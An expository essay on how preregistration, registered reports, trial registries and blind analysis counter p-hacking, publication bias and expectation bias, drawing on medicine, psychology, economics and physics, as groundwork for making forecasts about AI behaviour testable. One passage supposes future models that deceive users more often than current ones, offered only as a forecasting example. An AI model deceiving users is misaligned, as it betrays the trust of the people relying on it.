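# Preregistration, registered reports and blind analysis as models for predicting AI behaviour

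## How knowing the results distorts what gets reported

Preregistration, registered reports and blind analysis are procedures in which scientists commit to their methods before they know the results. In a preregistration, researchers deposit a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses and methods. A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before its results exist. In a blind analysis, the analysts cannot see the answer until they have fixed their method. Medicine, psychology and particle physics adopted different versions of these rules for much the same reason: people who can see the results while they are still making decisions tend to make decisions that suit the results. Whether the same rules could work for predictions about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, depends on what each rule prevents.

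### Tests, p-values and power

Suppose a team gives a new blood-pressure drug to one group of patients and the usual drug to another. The groups will differ somewhat at the end even if the drugs are equally good, because no two groups of people are alike. The team uses a hypothesis test to judge whether the difference is bigger than chance would readily produce. They assume that there is no true difference (the null hypothesis) and calculate the p-value, the probability, on that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers in most fields call a p-value below 0.05 "statistically significant" and reject the null hypothesis. The p-value is not the probability that the new drug is useless. A non-significant result also does not show that there is no effect, as Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) point out in *Statistically significant results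 from low-power analyses*.

A false positive is a reported effect that does not exist. When there is no real effect, a single test chosen in advance has a one in twenty chance of coming out significant at the 5% threshold. Power is the probability that a study will reach significance if the true effect has a given size. Designers of large clinical trials usually aim for 80% or 90%. Effect size is how large a difference is, whether or not it is significant. Researchers often express it in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. If patients' changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, a drug that lowers pressure by 2 mmHg more than the comparison drug has an effect size of 0.2.

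The 5% cap holds only if nobody uses the results to decide which test to run or whether to report it. People break that condition when they choose among analyses after seeing what each one gives, or publish only the studies that worked. They also stop looking for mistakes when the answer looks right, which distorts even plain measurements that involve no test.

### Choosing among analyses

When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Across k independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, describes a deliberate demonstration in which a journalist and a documentary filmmaker took 18 measurements on 15 people, a handful of whom had eaten extra chocolate for a few weeks. If the measurements are independent,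 the chance of at least one false positive is 60%. Three results were significant, and the team reported only those, "proving" among other things that chocolate makes people lose weight.

Analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, so the formula overstates the risk of a false positive for a given number of tests. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated the risk for realistic choices by running them on 15,000 simulated samples of random noise. They called these choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible decisions that a researcher can make either way after seeing results. A researcher who measures two correlated outcomes, and may report either one or their average, gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. One who tests 20 people per group, and adds ten more per group if the result isn't significant, gets one 7.7% of the time. Freedom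 to choose whether and how to include gender in the analysis gives a rate of 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions gives 12.6%. A researcher who uses all four gets a false positive 61% of the time.

The same three psychologists then ran a real experiment and obtained an impossible result. Undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). Every statement in the short write-up was true, but it omitted important details. The experimenters had tested 34 students, not just the 20 they mentioned, and had dropped a third group who heard a different song. They had also asked ten further questions and checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, with no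 rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

Simmons and colleagues did all this on purpose, but their explanation for why other researchers do it doesn't involve dishonesty. In about 30 psychology articles, they found different definitions of a "too fast" response, including the fastest 2.5% of responses, anything more than two standard deviations from the mean, and anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher who hopes for an effect can sincerely conclude that the rule that produces it is the right one. Nuzzo cites a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists. In it, 58% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, 43% admitted to discarding data only after checking how that affected the p-value, and many defended these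 practices.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics test framed around health care, and Republicans on one framed around the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees which pattern is in the data and runs the one test that now seems natural.

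A researcher who runs only one test, but chooses it after seeing the data, can truthfully deny having tried several. The p-value is still unreliable, because it is calculated over all the datasets that chance might have produced. If other datasets would have led the same researcher to other tests, each able to reach significance, then chance had more than one way to produce a publishable finding and the real false-positive rate is above 5%. Gelman and Loken found an example in two papers on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One team compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each found significance with its own rule, and neither had registered the rule beforehand.

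A team therefore needs to do more than list the analyses it ran. The American Statistical Association called for at least such a list. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that a valid p-value also requires knowing what the researchers would have done if the data had been different.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a good measure of how much results depend on defensible choices of analysis. For one claim from each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size. In their broader conclusions, 74% agreed with the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The project did not measure how often the original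 authors exploited these choices. But if about a quarter of competent analyses fail to support a claim, a researcher who prefers one result has considerable room to choose an analysis that favours it.

### Publishing selectively

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. The formula for repeated tests also applies here, with k as the number of teams. If twenty teams each run one flawless test of an effect that does not exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result. If one does, and only significant results are published, the literature contains a false positive even though no analyst made a mistake.

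When the effect is real, selecting for significant results inflates its reported size. If the drug has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and is tested on 50 patients per group, the standard error of the estimated difference, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The true effect is therefore one standard error from zero. A significant estimate has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39. That is nearly twice the true effect, so an accurate estimate could never be significant in this study. The study gives a significant result about 17% of the time, which is the power that *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives for any effect one standard error from zero.

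Because the estimates follow a bell curve, the average significant positive estimate equals the true effect plus the standard error times the ratio of the curve's height at the cut-off (0.252) to the area beyond it (0.169), or 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.49 ≈ 0.5. This is two and a half times the true effect. Doctors who read only the trials with significant positive results would expect a drop of 5 mmHg when the true drop is 2 mmHg.

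Significant results exaggerate effects less in larger studies. Jaksic and colleagues calculated that a study needs 394 patients per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2. In their simulations of a larger effect (0.5), significant results overstated the true effect by about 13% at 80% power but were nearly three times the true effect at 10% power. How large a study needs to be depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by about one percentage point or less, but this comparison needed a gap of 6.5 points to reach significance. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant estimates from such a survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would be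 in the wrong direction.

The strength of this selection is usually impossible to measure because unpublished studies are invisible. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) measured it using an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review, and keeps an archive of all of them. Of 221 experiments, roughly 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Differences in study quality cannot easily explain the gap, since every experiment had passed the same review and met a requirement for adequate statistical power. Most of the selection happened before any journal editor was involved. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the papers they did write, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication. Of 26 researchers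 who explained their decisions in detail, 15 thought a null result had no chance of publication. Two whose experiments had produced null results later published support for their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

A follow-up on the same programme, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), covers later projects and finds that researchers were still reluctant to write up null results, but substantially less so. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) is less encouraging. It used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Of the articles that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts. That figure excludes abstracts that mix null and positive findings, so it doesn't directly estimate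 how many null results go unreported. But 22% of the experiments that Franco and colleagues traced had null results, and it seems unlikely that political scientists in general predict their results correctly so much more often.

### Stopping the search for errors

Expectation bias is the effect of an expected answer on how people correct a measurement, check it and decide that it is finished. The physicist Frank Dunnington ended a 1932 paper on the electron by warning that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) discusses this warning and explains that every correction an experimenter finds may be valid, but the expected answer can still influence when they stop looking for more. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10 and everyone expects 8. Experimenters will search for a mistake that raises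 the measurement to 12 until they find it, but they will miss one that lowers it to 8 because the result looks right. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common experimenter bias in their field, and the history of speed of light measurements is the classic suspected case. They concede that nobody can prove what past experimenters were unconsciously doing. Nobody can know the size of the bias either, so physicists cannot allow for it in their error bars as they would for a faulty instrument.

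In 2013 a student trying to replicate one of Gelman's papers found that Gelman had the sign of a variable wrong, and Gelman said he no longer had confidence in the paper's crucial section. He told Nuzzo that coding errors often produce ridiculous results, which lead the analyst to look for the mistake, but that these results had "seemed perfectly reasonable". Nuzzo also describes a 2004 study in which observers followed discussions of 165 experiments at three molecular-biology laboratories. The scientists blamed 88% of unexpected results on the way they had run the experiment. They may often have been right, but they gave expected results little or no scrutiny, and some of those experiments had presumably gone wrong too.

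An analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found that over one in ten p-values was incorrect. Among the mistakes big enough to change whether a result was significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. Selective publication may explain part of this, because a mistake that makes a result significant also makes the paper more likely to be published.

### What each safeguard closes

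A trial registry is a public database in which researchers enter clinical trials, and the main outcomes they will measure, before starting. It works against selective publication because a trial that is never published still has an entry. Simmons and colleagues proposed that each paper disclose all its measures and conditions, but they acknowledged that this could not reveal experiments that nobody reports. They added that a registry would help only if its entries also disclosed the researchers' choices.

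A preregistration's analysis plan fixes those choices by specifying which data the researchers will use, which tests they will run and how they will interpret them. A sufficiently detailed plan eliminates the forking paths, because it settles what the team would have done with any dataset. Gelman and Loken cite three psychologists who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment on a big new sample with every decision fixed beforehand. Based on their first result, they had a better than 99% chance of success, but the p-value was 0.59. A plan alone, however, would not have stopped them from leaving the second experiment unpublished.

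In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before the results are known. This removes the researchers' main reason for giving up on a null result, so it addresses the problem of unpublished null results more directly than a register does. Reviewers approve the methods at the same time, which also limits the choice among analyses. Neither a register nor a registered report does much about a programming error that happens to give the expected answer.

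Blind analysis hides the result from analysts while they work, so they cannot decide when to stop checking, or make other choices, based on whether the result looks right. Klein and Roodman insist that blinding solves only this problem. It does not fix a bad instrument or oblige anyone to publish.

Forecasts about AI are open to the same distortions. Suppose a researcher predicts that the next generation of models will deceive users more often than the current one. Once the new model arrives, the researcher may be able to choose among several tests of deception and leave several other predictions unreported. Rerunning an experiment on a model also takes little effort, so the researcher can keep adjusting the set-up until the expected result appears. A prediction about a model not yet built is informative only if nobody could adjust it to fit the outcome. The question is which of these safeguards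 can prevent such adjustment when the forecaster has to commit before knowing what the model will be able to do or which tests will still be worth running.

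## Trial registries: making every study visible before its result is known

How much a trial registry can reveal depends on what researchers must enter in it. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, requires each trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations and recruitment status, according to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It also requires the primary outcome, the measurement by which the researchers will judge the treatment, and the secondary outcomes, the other effects they plan to measure.

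Suppose the registry entry for a trial of a new blood-pressure drug lists the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks as the primary outcome. If the drug fails on that measure but patients' cholesterol happens to fall, the researchers cannot present cholesterol as their main target without contradicting the entry. Reporting a different primary outcome from the registered one, without saying so, is called outcome switching. The entry still lets the researchers decide, after seeing the data, how to handle patients who dropped out, whether to adjust for age and which readings to discard as faulty, so they need an analysis plan to fix those choices in advance.

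### How registration became compulsory

The US Congress created ClinicalTrials.gov through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, which required trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases to be registered. The registry opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors of leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. Trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before the first patient enrolled, and trials already under way by 13 September (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). The registration rate rose by 73% in five months of 2005, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant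 trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

The editors' rule affects only researchers who want to publish. A company that would rather not publish a failed trial loses nothing if journals refuse it. A second US law, passed in 2007, made registration a legal duty for most drug and device trials and added a database of results to ClinicalTrials.gov. As Wicks and Clissold (2026) note in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, sponsors must post results within a year of primary completion, the date on which researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. This applies whether or not a journal ever accepts a paper. But the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, which tracks compliance on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, counts the duty as effectively in force only for trials due after January 2018.

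### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them between 1970 and 2012, and each had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no significant difference. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, but none of the earlier teams had.

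Kaplan and Irvin wrote that their design could not show cause, although Mayor's news report on the study had the headline *Transparency rules lead to large fall in positive trial results, analysis finds*. Their best evidence for a causal link is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. Many of the earlier researchers had that freedom, since 23% of the papers published before 2000 did not specify a primary outcome. So outcome switching could have produced the earlier success rate, but this doesn't show that it did.

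Some rival explanations for the drop in successes fit the data badly. The share of trials with a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the drop probably didn't come from testing more drugs against other effective drugs, which are harder to beat. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and company sponsorship would normally push results towards benefit. Unpublished failures cannot explain the earlier successes either. Kaplan and Irvin's search found ten unpublished trials, and even if all ten had been early failures, the earlier success rate would still have been 43%.

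Other explanations are possible. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which leaves less for any new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin reply that trials against a placebo and trials against an active treatment gave similar results, but patients on a placebo also receive the better ordinary care, so this does not rule out the explanation. Outside investigators initiated most of the earlier trials, whereas the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have favoured questions whose answers were uncertain. The treatments also changed, with eight of the later trials but only a few of the earlier ones testing hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fatty acids.

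The later trials also had harder tests of success. About half of the earlier trials used an intermediate measure such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing any deaths. Only four of the later trials did so. But this difference explains little of the fall, because among trials that used deaths, heart attacks, strokes or other clinical events, the share that found a benefit still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21.

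The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers can only have registered them part-way through, and two of the 18 were published in 2000. Registering late might still discourage researchers from changing the outcome when they write up the trial, but it cannot have affected the design. Registration may well have contributed to the fall, but with 55 trials and so many changes around the same date, nobody can tell how much.

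### Registered and unregistered trials compared

Comparing trials from the same period avoids the problem that medicine changed over time. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012, of which 593 had registry entries. The main result was positive in 52.1% of the registered trials and 60.9% of the unregistered ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding and several features of the methods, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive result. The risk ratio was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.78 to 0.98. The gap before adjustment was nine percentage points, far smaller than the 49 points between Kaplan and Irvin's two periods.

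Even the smaller gap may have little to do with registration. If registration works by committing researchers to an outcome, trials registered in advance should report fewer positive results than trials registered late. But the risk ratios were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Perhaps more careful teams are both more likely to register and less likely to produce false positives. However, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Odutayo and colleagues used the primary outcome given in the published paper, so a trial still counted as positive if its team had switched to a more favourable outcome. They also looked only at published trials, so they could not detect whether registration affects which trials get published.

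Dechartres and colleagues compared trials registered in advance with trials of the same treatment that were registered late or not at all. They used 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials on one question. They measured benefit by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio in the late or unregistered trials was on average 0.81 times the ratio in trials registered in advance. If the trials registered in advance found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, the others would typically find a cut of about 35%.

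That would be a large bias, but the confidence interval (0.65 to 1.02) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The trials registered in advance were also bigger, with a median of 242 patients against 87 in the unregistered trials, and selective publication exaggerates results more in small trials. Dechartres and colleagues had too few meta-analyses to separate the effect of registration from that of trial size. After seeing the result, they decided not to enlarge their sample, because the result would have driven the decision to enlarge it.

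Two studies of single fields found no difference in results between registered and unregistered trials. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) compared trials of new cancer drugs in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* and found that both groups were equally likely to favour the drug. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* covers 169 acupuncture trials, in which 52.7% of the registered trials and 55.9% of the unregistered ones had a significant main result.

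### What a complete list revealed about antidepressants

To find out what is missing from published papers, researchers need a list of every trial and its result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for the drugs it approves. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application, specify the methods in advance and report the results those methods produce. They also submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

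The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of those as negative or questionable and 11 in papers that conveyed a positive result, and the remaining 22 were never published. A doctor who had read every paper would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), whereas the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). In each of the 11 misleading papers, the drug had failed on its primary outcome and the researchers highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the papers left out the failed outcome.

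The average effect size was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published literature exaggerated the drugs' benefit by about a third. The FDA's own results for the trials that reached a journal average 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished trials added roughly 0.06, and the way researchers reported the published trials added roughly 0.04. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

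The 2022 update applied the same method to four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, after the journal editors' rule took effect. The following figures come from the update, which slightly revised the count for the older drugs.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Share of trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
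| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exaggeration halved in absolute terms but fell less as a share of the true effect, from 32% to 21%. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, though this restriction favours the journals because those doses tend to be the ones that worked.

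The update also lists the public registry number of each trial that had one. All 22 trials with a number were published in a journal, although two failed trials appeared only in a joint paper. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published, and all six had failed. One would expect this if registration made failures harder to hide. But five of the six tested the same drug, and the trials without numbers may simply have been older. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have been enough to cause it.

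The FDA's list is complete because companies must supply it before they can sell a drug. The completeness of a public registry depends on how much pressure researchers are under to use it, and the same would be true of a public list of AI forecasts.

### Late entries, switched outcomes and missing results

Many researchers register their trials too late. Odutayo and colleagues found that only about 37% of the registered trials in their sample were registered before they began or within their first month. In the sample of Dechartres and colleagues, 54 of 225 trials were registered after data collection on the primary outcome had ended, when the researchers could already have known the result. Registration seems to be better among more recent trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals from 2017 to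 2021. Of these, 86% were registered, but a fifth of those were registered late, so 31% of all the trials had not been registered in advance. Journals could refuse to publish such trials, but Turner and colleagues point out that many journals that officially support the editors' rule still publish them.

Registering a trial on time does not stop researchers from switching outcomes. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials from three specialties. Only 147 had a registry entry that predated the end of the trial and clearly specified the primary outcome. In 46 of these (31%), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. The reviewers could determine whom or what the change favoured in 23 of the 46 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project later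 checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. It found discrepancies serious enough for a letter to the editor in 58 of 67 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, so most readers would not have learned of the discrepancies.

Many sponsors also ignore the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of the trials required to post results under the US law had done so on time, and 64% had done so at all, whether on time or late. The FDA (2026) has since estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and in March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows fines, but the agency has rarely enforced it. By April 2026 it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, none of which had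 led to a penalty, according to Columbia Gorge News. Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026).

European regulators set a similar one-year deadline. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, describes an academic study that found half of all medicine trials in Europe were breaking the transparency law. After health groups complained, the agency began publishing quarterly figures, which show that under 10% of trials whose results are due now lack them. An independent dashboard gives a different rate, possibly because it cannot account for deadline extensions. Regulators do not appear to check whether the posted documents are complete, and earlier research found some that lacked basic outcome data.

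Companies sometimes report trial results more reliably than public institutions do. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, among trials completed in France in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector trials had results in registries within three years.

### Missing studies and changed outcomes

A registry can expose both unreported studies and changed outcomes, but the evidence is stronger for its ability to expose unreported studies. Anyone with a list of trials and their due dates can count the missing results, which is how the FDA could identify thousands of trials at once. To find a changed outcome, someone has to compare the registry entry with the paper and decide whether a phrase like "improvement in symptoms" means the same thing in both. Missing studies were also the larger problem in the older antidepressant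 trials, where 22 trials were unpublished and 11 were misreported.

Kaplan and Irvin's result bears mainly on changed outcomes, because nearly all of the large heart trials were published. It is the most dramatic figure in this literature, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in which many other things also differed, and Odutayo and colleagues found no sign that registering in advance worked better than registering late. The case for exposing missing studies rests on a direct comparison between published papers and a full set of results. Even so, a public entry without results only lets readers see that a trial is missing. They cannot correct the average effect size without knowing what the trial found.

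A registry entry that names only the outcome would not prevent researchers from changing how they analyse it. Two trials of desvenlafaxine, a newer antidepressant, had registry numbers, and both failed. Researchers then pooled them in a joint paper, replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out with another, and got a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the results from the planned method, the p-value was 0.27.

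## Preregistered analysis plans in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists mean different things by "preregistration". In psychology the word implies an analysis plan. In economics it often means only an entry in the registry of the American Economic Association, which asks for a few basic facts about a trial and lets researchers decide whether to attach a plan. About half of them do, according to Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (P-hacking means adjusting or selecting analyses to get a significant p-value.)

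Brodeur and colleagues give "health outcomes" as an example of a vague entry and "incidence of cardiac arrest" as a specific one. If the team testing the blood-pressure drug registers "health outcomes", they can test blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, strokes and hospital admissions at the end of the trial, and truthfully describe whichever improved as the registered outcome. Registering "incidence of cardiac arrest" would prevent this. A detailed plan would also specify the analysis in advance, for example by committing the team to compare the share of patients who have a cardiac arrest within 12 months, counting everyone assigned to each group, with no adjustment for age.

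### Conflicting comparisons in psychology

Evidence that preregistration changes results comes from Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), who compared the main results of 93 preregistered papers and 900 randomly chosen papers without preregistration in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. Where possible, they expressed each result as a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two variables have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The median r was 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. For two groups of equal size, those values correspond to differences of about 0.32 and 0.77 standard deviations. Schäfer and Schwarz concluded that publication bias and questionable research practices had roughly doubled the effects in the published literature.

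But the two sets of papers also differed in other ways. Of the preregistered studies, 55% were replications (repeats of earlier experiments) and 17% were registered reports. Researchers may choose to repeat an experiment because they doubt its result, so replications would probably show small effects even without preregistration. The preregistered studies also had a median of 268 participants, against 89 in the others, and significant results exaggerate effects less in larger studies. The comparison papers went back to 1912, but this probably matters little, since Schäfer and Schwarz found no trend in effect size over time.

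Most of the gap came from studies that compared different groups of people, where the median was 0.12 with preregistration and 0.34 without. In studies that tested the same people under every condition, the medians were 0.31 and 0.38. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that the second design leaves less room for bias because it has more statistical power, but they had only 26 preregistered results from studies of that kind.

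Van den Akker and colleagues removed several of these differences by pairing each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year whose paper cited many of the same sources. The preregistered studies had all earned a journal badge or a prize for publishing preregistered work, and none were registered reports. The share of positive results was 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others. The average r was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.175), and the medians were 0.28 and 0.30. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include an advance calculation of how many participants were needed.

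Matching could legitimately shrink the difference by preventing comparisons between recent replications and a century of psychology on every subject. Excluding registered reports also matters, because journals agree to publish those whatever the results. All 193 preregistered studies had been through ordinary selection for publication, just like their matches, so the sample leaves out any preregistered study that got a null result and was never written up.

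The counting method may also have hidden a real effect. Schäfer and Schwarz recorded one key result per paper, whereas van den Akker and colleagues included results for less important hypotheses, and authors have less reason to improve those results. That may be why only 68% of the results in their unregistered studies were positive, when most earlier surveys of psychology found between 79% and 96%. Their estimate of the difference in effect size was also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.12 to an increase of 0.04. Their study therefore casts doubt on the idea that preregistration halves effects, but it is consistent with a moderate reduction.

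Researchers don't always cite this evidence accurately. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by van den Akker and colleagues, apparently this one, among its evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

### Registration with and without a plan in economics

Because economists can register a trial without a plan, Brodeur and colleagues could study registration and planning separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Economists had registered 83 of these trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

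Brodeur and colleagues looked for a surplus of results just above the 5% threshold for significance, 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance alone should not produce a jump in the number of results at that point, so a surplus suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results were significant, or that results just below the threshold went unpublished. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it misses manipulation that takes a result well past the threshold.

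Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results within half a standard error of the 5% significance threshold, those from registered trials were two percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). Brodeur and colleagues also compared registered trials with each other. Near this threshold, results from trials with an analysis plan were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant than results from trials without one, and four of the five estimates of this gap were statistically significant. They found no such gap at the 10% threshold, which some economists also use.

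They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.67 for unregistered trials and 1.65 for registered trials. But among the registered trials, it was 1.38 for those with an analysis plan and 2.09 for those without.

These figures are weaker evidence for plans than they look. Brodeur and colleagues call the analysis of plans exploratory because they thought of it after registering their own study. Trials with plans had significantly fewer just-significant results than registered trials without plans, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. Plans may therefore help, or registered trials without plans may be unusually bad. Some of those trials may have been registered only because a journal required it, as the American Economic Association's journals have done for field experiments since 2018. Brodeur and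 colleagues also warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

They found no clear evidence that specific descriptions of outcomes reduced p-hacking either. But a specific description can only restrict the outcomes it covers, and about a third of the results in the registered articles were for outcomes missing from their registrations.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies of other fields have found fewer positive results with preregistration, although the size of the difference varies widely. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of those that were preregistered and 56.7% of those that weren't. But in 69% of these preregistered papers, the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one.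 Most of these registrations can't have held researchers to the hypothesis they published, so the gap may reflect the kind of researcher who preregisters.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies that tested for links between brain measurements and psychological characteristics. Only 26 of them mentioned a preregistration. At least one link was significant in 81% of the preregistered studies and 97% of the others. Sample sizes were similar in the two groups.

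The largest gap between registered and unregistered studies in how often hypotheses were supported comes from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh whose administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and resolve ambiguities before accepting it. Almost every submission has needed revision, and nobody can change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered studies from the same journals.

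Parapsychology is a useful test of research methods because, if psychic abilities do not exist, about 5% of its hypotheses should succeed by chance. Even a 16% success rate would then be too high. Wiseman and Watt note that a preregistered plan does not prevent faults in the experiment itself, such as poor randomisation or letting participants pick up clues through their ordinary senses.

Wiseman and Watt argue that scrutiny of plans could explain why they found a large difference while van den Akker and colleagues found none. This is plausible, but their comparison also favours the registry, which Watt co-founded. They included registered studies whose results appeared only on the registry's website, whereas every unregistered study had been published in a journal, so some of the difference may be publication bias. Researchers had also posted no results for 15 of the 53 confirmatory studies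 on the registry.

### Departures from the plan

A plan can restrict researchers only if they follow it or disclose their departures from it. *Comparing dream to reality* covers 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) found departures in all 100 preregistered meta-analyses it examined. The median was nine departures per meta-analysis, and most departures were undisclosed. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of papers either followed the plan or disclosed every departure.

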